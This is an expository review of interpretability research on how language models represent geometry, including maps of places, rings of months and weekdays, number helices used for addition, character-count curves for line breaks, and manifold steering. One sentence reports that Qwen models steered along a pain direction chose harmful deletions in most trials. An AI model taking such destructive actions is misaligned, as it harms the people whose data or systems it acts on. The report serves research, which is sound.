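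Sofroniew and colleagues also varied the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and found that the activation of the emotion vectors changed with it. Only the number differs between versions, so the word associations captured by averaged word vectors can't explain much of the change.

In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by contrasting painful situations with controls such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random painful sentence scores higher than a random control. The models reached 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out natural-language sentences. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 from static embeddings, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword method. But his static direction barely separated pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), whereas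 all 25 models distinguished the two.

Tagliabue and colleagues then ran the static control themselves. They found the basic separation in the static embeddings too, but not other properties of the axis. In the language models, scores on the axis were about one standard deviation higher for conversations in which a user mistreats the model than for ones in which the user is suffering. The gap was at most 0.3 in the static embeddings, and it was reversed in one of them. Changing insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" lowered the score in at least 22 of the 25 models, although almost all the words stayed the same. This is good evidence that the models encode who the harm is aimed at. It doesn't show that they represent pain of their own because, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge, the axis may track the pain of whoever is about to speak.

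Both successful tests change the property while keeping the words nearly the same. An equivalent test for maps would use places whose names suggest the wrong location, such as Paris, Texas.

### A map, or associations that yield one

On one reading of these results, Llama-2 has a map. It computes a place's position from its name over its first layers, more accurately than word vectors allow. The same probe directions largely work for different kinds of place, such as cities and natural landmarks, and individual neurons respond to location. On the other reading, the model has a huge number of associations, and the map appears only when a probe fitted to the true coordinates combines those associations. Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding hasn't shown that language models have maps, but he doesn't claim that they lack them.

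Gurnee and Tegmark suggest an intermediate possibility, that the model has reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Whether this counts as a map depends on how the reference points are arranged. If France is no closer to Germany than to Peru in activation space, the model has only a list of countries, and their geographic layout comes from fitting the probe.

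Researchers can check this without a probe by comparing distances directly. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did so for 100 countries in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each country, they ranked the others by distance in the activations and by distance on the globe. The average correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. The activations therefore contain some geography, but much less than the probes' maps suggest, at least in this small model and when distances are measured across every direction in the activations.

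Association and knowledge are also not sharply distinct, because learning associations can be a way of acquiring knowledge. Descriptions of neighbouring towns share vocabulary because the towns share weather, roads and a language, and seasonal words cluster because the seasons are real. We would say that someone who learned geography only from books knows where Peru is. It is better to ask what the model can do with what it has learned, especially in cases the text didn't cover.

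Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained three language models on Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, leaving out whole areas. Describing a location from the training data requires only memory, while describing one in a missing area requires some grasp of how the city varies from place to place. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recall. Those that received a continuous encoding, in which nearby places have similar vectors, did better in the missing areas. A model can therefore be better at one task without being better at the other. But the models that did better in the missing areas were given a map-like input, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces a map.

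Williams argues that what counts as success for a model depends on how it was trained. Pretraining rewards probable text, true or not, whereas later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true. He proposes shifting a model's activations towards the real relations, then separately towards the word statistics, and comparing which shift improves its answers more. This test works only where the relations and the statistics differ. They probably do for Australia, because its capital is Canberra but people may mention it more often with Sydney.

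### Comparing the map with the model's answers

Static embeddings produce no answers, so they have no bearing on causal or behavioural findings. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Modell shifted the release years a model gave by steering along his time curve. Sofroniew and colleagues raised Claude's preference for activities by adding the "blissful" vector and lowered it by adding the "hostile" one. Tagliabue and colleagues found that Qwen models steered with the pain direction chose harmful deletions in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without steering. The researchers had first fine-tuned these models, but only to stop them from avoiding the task by denying that they have experiences.

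Chen and colleagues ran the most direct causal test of maps. They gave GPT-Neo prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and moved the city's activation to make a probe's estimate of its coordinates more or less accurate. Moving the activation away from the true location cut the model's accuracy on the prompts to almost zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.0018, or about one answer in 550.

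Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best. But a large enough push in a harmful direction can also ruin an activation, which would be little evidence about maps. A separate classifier, which predicted the country from the last layer, gave a more specific result. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the scores of Argentina and Brazil and lowered those of Japan and China, though not by enough to change the answer. Random changes had no effect on the classifier's accuracy. These results suggest that later layers carry the position forward, but Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't compare these moves with changes that follow word statistics.

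If a model uses its map, mistakes on the map should predict mistakes in its answers. Other work covers parts of this comparison. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe trained to detect errors to choose among several of a model's answers. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, so the activations contained information about correctness that the model's usual answer didn't reflect. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models explored a space and then wrote out a map of it, and errors in these maps were related to the models' failures on later tasks. However, those maps were text written on request, and the models' internal information seemed richer.

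Even a map that can be decoded and affects the output may play only a small part in how a model reaches its answers. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered spatial variables with an R² of at most 0.40. Patching the middle layers changed the answers, but the spatial features varied between tasks and influenced decisions only weakly. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on movement through space. By layer 8, one had formed an internal representation of its position and no longer needed the list of past moves. Others still depended on that list, even after further training had improved the structure of their representations.

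To test whether errors on a probe's map predict a model's wrong answers about geography, researchers would have to check whether those errors predict the answers better than a static embedding's errors do. They would also have to rule out errors that come from the probe itself, for instance by keeping only those that recur across probes trained on different places.

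## Whether models calculate with the shape

A model can use a family's vectors without using their arrangement. Suppose we replace the vector for Monday with the one for Thursday, and the model's answer changes to match. This shows that later layers use the information about which day it is. They use the arrangement only if their calculation also depends on where the days lie relative to one another, for example if they add three days by turning the vector three sevenths of the way round the ring. A model could instead treat the seven positions as labels and look up the relevant facts about each day. The swap alone therefore doesn't establish the fourth premise, that later layers use the arrangement to produce answers.

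### Moving a day round its ring

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and offsets of one to seven days make 49 prompts, and the same design for months makes 144. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month questions correctly and Mistral 125, but Llama got only 29 of the weekday questions right and Mistral 31. GPT-2 got 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as guessing would get, even though it has both rings.

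They then changed the starting day inside the two larger models. They took the activations at the day's token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a probe that maps each activation to a position on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. The averaging removes any information about Monday that the activation might hold outside the circle. If the model relies on this circle for the starting day, it should answer "two days from Monday" with Saturday.

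In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer was on average 2.58 logits ahead of the old one, or odds of about 13 to 1. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) A circle in the plane Engels and colleagues had found earlier with an SAE worked nearly as well, at 2.01 logits. When they moved the point to other angles and distances from the centre, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

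The experiment shows that later layers can recover the starting day from two dimensions of the activation. It changes the input to the calculation and observes the answer, so it gives little evidence about the steps in between. The layers could pass this test by rotating the point around the circle, or by identifying the day as "Thursday" and looking up the answer.

Engels and colleagues found some of the steps in this calculation by patching individual parts of the model. Attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt at layers 15 to 17, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) there compute the answer, which becomes visible around layers 20 to 25. The answers formed no obvious ring in the leading principal components. But when the researchers subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day and the offset separately, a clear ring appeared at layer 25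 of Mistral. They suggested that the model might be rotating a circle, as small networks trained only on clock-like arithmetic do.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues examined this middle stage in Llama 3.1 8B. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answers 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on the 24-hour clock.

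They first had to find where the activation at the last token holds the starting month, the offset and the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from the effect of patching it. Take the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer "two months after October", which is December. The patch is

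h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh)

where h is the activation in the second prompt, h_c is the one in the first, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts R until the patched model gives the expected answers. The researchers trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. For months and weekdays, eight dimensions out of 4,096 worked best.

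The results indicate that the MLP in layer 18 takes in the starting month and the offset, and that its output determines the answer. Just before this MLP, swapping the starting month gave the expected answer for 93% of the test pairs, and swapping the offset did so for 98%. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer itself worked 85% of the time for months and 98% for weekdays.

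That output doesn't seem to be a position on the ring of months. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the ring of starting months was visible at the month's own token throughout. The late appearance is weak evidence by itself, because they searched only the top five principal components, where Engels and colleagues had already found that other information hides the ring.

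Patching between calendar questions and ordinary sums gives much stronger evidence. On a ring of twelve months, 2 and 14 are the same point. If the MLP produced a position on that ring, its output for "six months after August" would be the same as for "one month after January". Feucht and colleagues copied the output for the August question into prompts of the form "a+b=", and the model tended to answer 14. The intermediate result is thus a number:

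six + August → 6 + 8 = 14 → February

Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. For questions whose answer was March, the model gave 3 or 15, depending on the offset. The success rate includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. These errors may occur because calendar sums never reach 100, so the model can compute them without representing the hundreds digit.

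The same patch helps explain some of the model's mistakes. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Among month questions the model got wrong, the patch still revealed the right sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The reverse patch should make the model convert an ordinary sum into a date. When the researchers copied the output for "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered February. At layer 18, such patches worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers get from 14 to February, though the ring of answers appears during that conversion.

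### Circles with periods of two, five and ten

The sum is also arranged in circles, but their periods fit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to predict the sine and cosine of the angle n·360°/T, where n is the sum and T is the period. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. When the same probes were applied to the calendar questions, their outputs also formed circles with these periods.

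The table gives the angles for three sums. The first row is the ring of months, for comparison.

| Period | Sum of 2 | Sum of 13 | Sum of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (months) | 60° | 30° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 108° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 234° | 252° |

The numbers 13 and 14 are only 18° apart on the circle with period 20, so a little noise could make the model mistake one for the other. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When the researchers switched off two neurons that write to this circle, the model's probabilities spread to the neighbouring answers.

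Those two neurons are among 28, or 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, whose output points largely into the subspace for the sum. Each neuron takes two readings of the activation, multiplies them, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the product. In clock questions, for example, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large when both conditions hold, so the neuron works like one entry in an addition table for remainders, 0 + 1 = 1. The vectors from all the neurons with period 5 add up to one that points to roughly the right remainder.

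Removing the 28 neurons, or keeping only them, shows how much of the layer's computation they perform. These are the percentages of correct answers for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in this MLP off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |

The model uses the same neurons for all four tasks, which is good evidence for a shared adder. Its accuracy without them is still well above chance, so they are not its only way of reaching an answer.

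Steering gave less clear results. Feucht and colleagues set the positions on the number circles to those for a different sum, which moved the answers in the right direction on average. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius, and the effect varied between prompts, largely failing for "three months after January". The circles found by the probes therefore don't fully control what later layers do.

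Weekdays also fit the account less well than months, because it is unclear which number the model gives each day. The patching results made sense if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

They also argue against rotation because Llama 3.1 8B struggles when a sum passes the end of the cycle. It answered every month question correctly if the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the others. December to January is a step like any other on a ring, so rotation should work equally well for both kinds of question. However, this weakness may not be general. With offsets of up to 12 months, 78 of the 144 questions pass the end of the year. Llama 3.1 8B got about 52 of those right, while Llama 3 8B got 77 in the experiment by Engels and colleagues. The difference might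 come from the wording, the scoring or the version of the model. The patching results don't depend on this argument.

### Which stage each study changed

The two studies intervened at different places, and their experimental results are compatible.

| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Token changed | The starting day or month | The last token of the prompt |
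| Layers | Effective until attention copies the day or month, at layers 15 to 17 | Mainly layer 18 |
| What the change replaced | The starting member's position on its ring | The starting member, the offset, or their sum |
| Where a ring of answers appeared | Layer 25 of Mistral, once the inputs were subtracted | Layers 22 to 25 |

Together they suggest the following order of events. The ring at the word "August" identifies the month. Attention carries that information to the last token, where the MLP in layer 18 treats August as 8 and adds 6. Later layers convert 14 into February, which is then represented on a ring of months. The model has a ring of months before and after the addition, but the addition uses circles that represent numbers.

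The conflict is over how to interpret "unit of computation". The ring fits that description in the sense that the calculation starts from information held there, but Llama 3.1 8B, at least, doesn't add months by moving round the ring. Nobody has run the same patches on Mistral, so it might still add months this way. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers to month questions, 18 were a month next to the right one. A slightly inaccurate rotation would produce such mistakes, but so would counting the starting month as the first month added.

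### The number helix

If calendar sums depend on the geometry of numbers, we need to know how well that geometry explains ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that the activation at a number a contains

c·a + Σ [ p_T·cos(2πa/T) + q_T·sin(2πa/T) ], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

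where c and each p and q are directions in activation space. The first term moves along a line as the number grows, while the others go round four circles. With a single circle this would be an ordinary helix, so they call the full shape a generalized helix. It has nine directions in all.

To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula gives for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no effect. The formula also worked for numbers left out of the fit, so one can calculate a working vector for such a number from the positions of the others. This is better evidence about the arrangement than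 swapping one weekday for another, because unrelated labels would not allow such a prediction.

The helix is also better for adding than a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add numbers along it. For answers below 100, they got less than 20% right, compared with more than 80% for the model. For numbers from 0 to 99, even an R² of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

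In GPT-J, they traced the addition through four stages. The first layers place a and b on helices, and attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The third stage could use the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

which gives the position of the sum on each circle from the positions of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this multiplication in the model. They showed what goes into the MLPs and what comes out, but the step between remained a hypothesis. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama do multiply two readings of the activation, but in ordinary addition each reading responds to both numbers, so they don't match the terms of the identity one for one.

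GPT-J's mistakes also fit the helix. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were exactly 10 too small and 28% were exactly 10 too large. Two numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only in their positions on the line and on the circle with the longest period.

The helix doesn't explain everything these models do with numbers. In GPT-J, it did worse than nine principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0, so the model probably uses other structure for those tasks. The helix for the answer also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models.

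Kumar and colleagues later found a similar difference between the models. They compared the drop in accuracy from removing the directions that a shape occupies at the equals sign with the drop from removing the whole subspace found by a probe. Averaged over all the quantities and layers they tested, accuracy fell by 7.7 points in the first case and 12.6 in the second, so the shape accounted for 61% of the effect. For addition alone, the share was 70% in GPT-J, 43% in Pythia and 32% in Llama, where accuracy fell by only 2 points.

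Removing the 28 neurons had a much larger effect on Llama, cutting its accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. The difference may arise because Kumar and colleagues removed one quantity at a time and averaged over five layers, including early ones where removal does almost nothing. They also did not test layer 18. Their figures suggest that no single fitted shape accounts for Llama's addition, which is compatible with a group of neurons writing to several circles at once.

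### Counting characters along a curve

The clearest case of a model calculating with a curve is predicting where a line of text ends. Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width, and the length of the next word. Its input gives none of these directly, because tokens are only identification numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

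They wrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but, as with the years, that doesn't mean the model represents the count along a straight line.

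Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. The first removed it, which made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. The second used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and whose next word was "aluminum". The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the subspace's six dimensions.

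Like the evidence for the weekday circle, the evidence so far shows that the model uses the count. Gurnee and colleagues went further by examining the weights that operate on the curve. The current count lies on one curve, and the width of the previous line lies on another, at the token for the line break. The model has to compare the two, and it does so with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A head transforms the activation at the current token into a query and the activation at each earlier token into a key, and it attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query.

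A simplified version with circles shows why a curve helps. Put the count i and the width k on circles at angles ωi and ωk, and let the head turn the count by a further ωε. The dot product is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The head's score is largest when k − i = ε, meaning exactly ε characters remain. The score depends only on the difference, so one rotation works for every line width. If the values were represented along a straight line, a head could only multiply them. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would then score 2,250, and a count of 60 in an 80-character line would score 4,800, although the first line is much closer to its end.

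The extra dimensions make the comparison sharper. Suppose the circle has 150 positions and ε is 5. With 5 characters left, the dot product is 1, and with 20 left it is still 0.81. On a second circle with a period of 30, the same two cases give 1 and −1. A curve that combines slow and fast waves can therefore distinguish both nearby and distant counts.

Gurnee and colleagues found this alignment in the model's weights. Before a head transforms them, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the direction for each count has a cosine similarity close to 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The model has several of these boundary heads, with different offsets. One responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters are left, but the sum of the heads' outputs separates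 all the distances.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Since the same activation contains both, a flat boundary can separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to average activations identified line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

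This account also led Gurnee and colleagues to a way of disrupting the count. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks a new section in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" in the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more.

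Parts of the mechanism are still unknown, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how exact the curve has to be. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model to place its character counts on an idealized helix. This made the helix more exact, raising its R² from 0.69 to 0.93, and reduced the average error in the position of line breaks to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the line-breaking task reduced the error more, to 4.6 characters, although it raised the R² only to 0.73.

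### What each calculation needs from the shape

Line breaking requires comparing a count with a width, which are in the same unit but at different tokens. Attention uses dot products, and the dot product of two points on a curve can measure the difference between their positions. Storing the result for every pair of up to 150 counts and 150 widths would also be wasteful. The calculation therefore depends directly on how the counts are arranged relative to one another.

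A calendar question combines a month with a number. Llama 3.1 8B converts the month into a number and uses an adder that it already needs for ordinary sums. To calculate with the ring of months instead, it would have to turn "six" into a rotation by half a circle, and it would need different sets of rotations for weekdays and for hours. The method it uses only requires the twelve months to have distinguishable positions on the ring. The months could be in any order, as long as the layers reading the ring had learned which position means which month.

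How each shape arises supports the same conclusion about whether the model uses it. Word statistics alone can produce the ring of months, so a model may have the ring without needing it. The character count isn't in the input, so Claude's first two layers have to construct it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a single attention head in the first layer contributes little more than a straight line, so several heads have to combine their outputs to produce the curve. A model is unlikely to learn such an elaborate construction unless the result helps it predict text. This argument rests on only a few cases, so it is a reason to look for a use but can't replace an intervention.

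The comparison also suggests that a ring of months might be useful for questions like "How many months are there between July and September?" Like line breaking, this question involves two members of the same family, and a dot product between their positions on the ring would give the distance. Feucht and colleagues left such questions out of their study, along with questions that count backwards.

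## What steering along a shape can and cannot show

Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8. In the model's later layers, however, the activations for its answers to such questions lie on a ring, and moving an activation around that ring changes the answer in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues demonstrated this in an attempt to show that the geometry of activations shapes what a model does. They fitted one curve to the model's activations and another to its outputs, then tested whether moving along one curve also moves the model along the other.

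### A second curve, in the outputs

The questions were simple additions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The activation curve is a spline through the average layer-28 activation for each correct answer. For the output curve, Wurgaft's team recorded the probability the model gave to each member of the family and the combined probability of all other tokens, then averaged these for each correct answer.

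When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday. The average outputs for neighbouring days therefore overlap, and the seven of them form a loop in calendar order. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that have nothing in common.

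Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages.

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order of the members. A distance along a curve is a sum of steps, so two curves that pass through the same members in the same order give similar distances even if their individual steps are unrelated. If the steps between the 91 ages varied at random on each curve, typically by half the average step, the two sets of distances would still correlate at about 0.98. For weekdays and months, the order came from the angles of the activations in their first two principal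 components, so the agreement in order is a real finding.

On a flat, round ring, straight-line distances would correlate with distances around the ring at about 0.98. The correlation for months is much lower, which suggests that their loop is far from flat and round.

### Round the ring or straight across it

Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model from one day to another along two paths between the days' centroids, one following the curve and one straight. They marked 50 points on each path. At each point, they put the corresponding activation into the model at the last token of 16 prompts, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the outputs.

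The perfect weekday ring shows what can go wrong on the straight line. If two days are s steps apart, the midpoint of the line between them lies at a distance from the centre of

r·cos(s · 360°/14)

where r is the radius of the ring. Between Monday and Tuesday this is 90% of the radius, so the line stays near the ring. Between Monday and Thursday it is only 22%, and the point is close to no day in particular. The first two columns below give its distance from each day, compared with the point halfway round the arc. The last column replaces the ring with seven vectors that are all equally far apart. All distances are in units of r, the distance of each day from the centre.

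| Distance to | Ring, halfway along the straight line | Ring, halfway along the arc | Equally distant days, halfway along the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| Monday and Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Sunday and Friday | 1.15 | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.32 |

In the experiment, steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering straight across made it jump between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. According to the interpretability company Goodfire's account of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path also produced tokens that aren't days of the week. These tokens would make sense if later layers score each day by how far the activation lies in that day's direction. The straight path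 passes near the centre, where the days differ less on this measure, so other words can become more probable.

The choice of path matters more for some pairs of concepts than for others. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies steering between the personas a model can adopt, reports that curved and straight paths nearly coincide where the shape is locally flat. It uses the ratio of the distance along the curve to the straight-line distance to predict when following the curve will help. On the weekday ring, that ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday.

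To compare the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), and summed these distances over the path. They call the sum the energy, and a lower energy means more natural outputs.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

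The curve did better by a factor of about 2.8 on average, but the two methods differed in more than the path they followed. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 leading principal components of each prompt's activation, while steering straight across replaced the whole activation with an average. Some of the straight path's extra energy may come from that replacement. The replacement can't easily explain why unrelated tokens peaked near the middle of some straight paths, because it was just as complete at the ends.

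A more serious problem is that the spline passes exactly through every centroid. On its way from Monday to Thursday, it reaches the average activation for questions whose answer is Tuesday, then the one for Wednesday, so the model should give those answers in that order wherever the two centroids lie. Even if the seven days were equally far apart and formed no ring, a curve drawn through them in calendar order would still produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way.

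Teleportation, where steering in a straight line jumps from Monday to Thursday without passing through the days between, doesn't settle whether later layers depend on how the days are arranged either. On a flat ring, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is slightly closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to the two ends. If all the days were equally far apart, the midpoint would be much closer to the ends, so a jump would be expected. The real centroids probably combine both arrangements, with a ring in some dimensions and extra separation between the days in others. Orderly steering shows that the path passes through the right places, but it shows much less about whether later layers depend on their arrangement.

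### Starting from the outputs

The reverse experiment is better evidence, because its search for activations doesn't follow the activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, such as the one from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 sets of target probabilities on it. They then searched for activations that would make the model produce those targets, starting from a straight line between the two centroids. An R² of 1 would mean the path they found lay exactly on the activation curve.

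| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found from the outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

In all four tasks, the search left the straight line and moved towards the curve. But the target outputs between Thursday and Sunday include those typical of Friday and Saturday, so the search had to find activations that produce those answers. The restrictions on the search also favoured activations similar to natural ones. The search could change only 32 principal components, which are directions in which natural activations vary a lot. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also penalised activations of unusual length, to keep the search away from what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". Activations far from the curve can apparently produce much the same outputs, so the outputs alone don't identify the curve.

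*Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a follow-up on the same model, layer and tasks, learned its paths from distances between outputs, without a spline or labelled prompts. Its outputs were more natural than those of both earlier methods on weekdays, by a factor of 12, and on months, by a factor of 2.4, but less natural on letters and ages. If a different path can give more natural outputs than the spline, then natural outputs can't show that the spline is the shape the model uses. The paper claims only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists.

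Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small video model that predicts the position of a car in a valley. The distances along its two curves correlated at 0.996, but here the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from each activation's distance to the centroids, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The pictures the model generated are more informative. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas steering along the straight line made the car blurry.

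### Steering release dates

Modell steered Llama 2-7b at an earlier stage, where the model is still processing the name of a work and has not yet reached the point of giving a date. He took 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, and asked the model when each one came out. At the last token of the title, he changed the activation x to

x + 100·φ(z)

where φ(z) is the point for year z on a three-dimensional version of his fitted time curve. He repeated this for target years across the whole range from 1950 to 2020 and at each of the model's 32 layers. His measure of success was the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target.

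The interventions had some success in shifting the answers towards the target years. They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, became much weaker after layer 15, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, probably because attention has by then copied the date to the token where the model answers. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when steered towards the 1950s.

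This is evidence that later layers read the date from the title's activation, so the intervention is closer to steering the concept than steering the answer. But it uses a strength of 100. In Modell's equations, φ(z) estimates what the year contributes to an activation, so the intervention adds about a hundred times the natural contribution. At that strength, the push towards 1975 differs from the push towards 1985 mainly in its direction. The experiment therefore tests whether the curve supplies a useful direction for each year, but provides little evidence about whether distances along the curve matter.

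### Moving the answer or changing the route to it

If changing an activation changes the output, later layers respond to that activation, but this doesn't show that the model normally reaches its answer by moving through the same positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering around the ring of answers to calendar questions works well, even though the model computes those answers by adding numbers.

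Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the geometry would be fully computed. Only four layers follow it, so the two curves may match because one is the model's representation of its answer and the other is the answer itself.

A further result on the larger Llama 3.1 70B fits this interpretation. When the weekday questions are grouped by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, each group's activations form a separate ring, and the rings stack roughly into a cylinder. Steering around the rings that were tested still produced the days in order, but the model was less confident on the rings for larger additions. Position at this late layer thus reflects both the answer and the model's confidence in it, as expected if the activation already encodes the output probabilities.

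Goodfire concludes that "representation geometry is a window into the inner world of neural networks", but the paper itself is more careful. It acknowledges that all its experiments manipulate outputs directly, and it leaves the intermediate quantities a model computes to future work. Steering the answer may be enough to control a model, but it provides evidence about only the last step of the model's reasoning.

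Steering earlier would avoid this problem, but there are also three general reasons for caution about interventions on part of an activation.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can change the output through a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns a number x into three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

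h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output is always x, and the signal passes through h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect it but is always 0.

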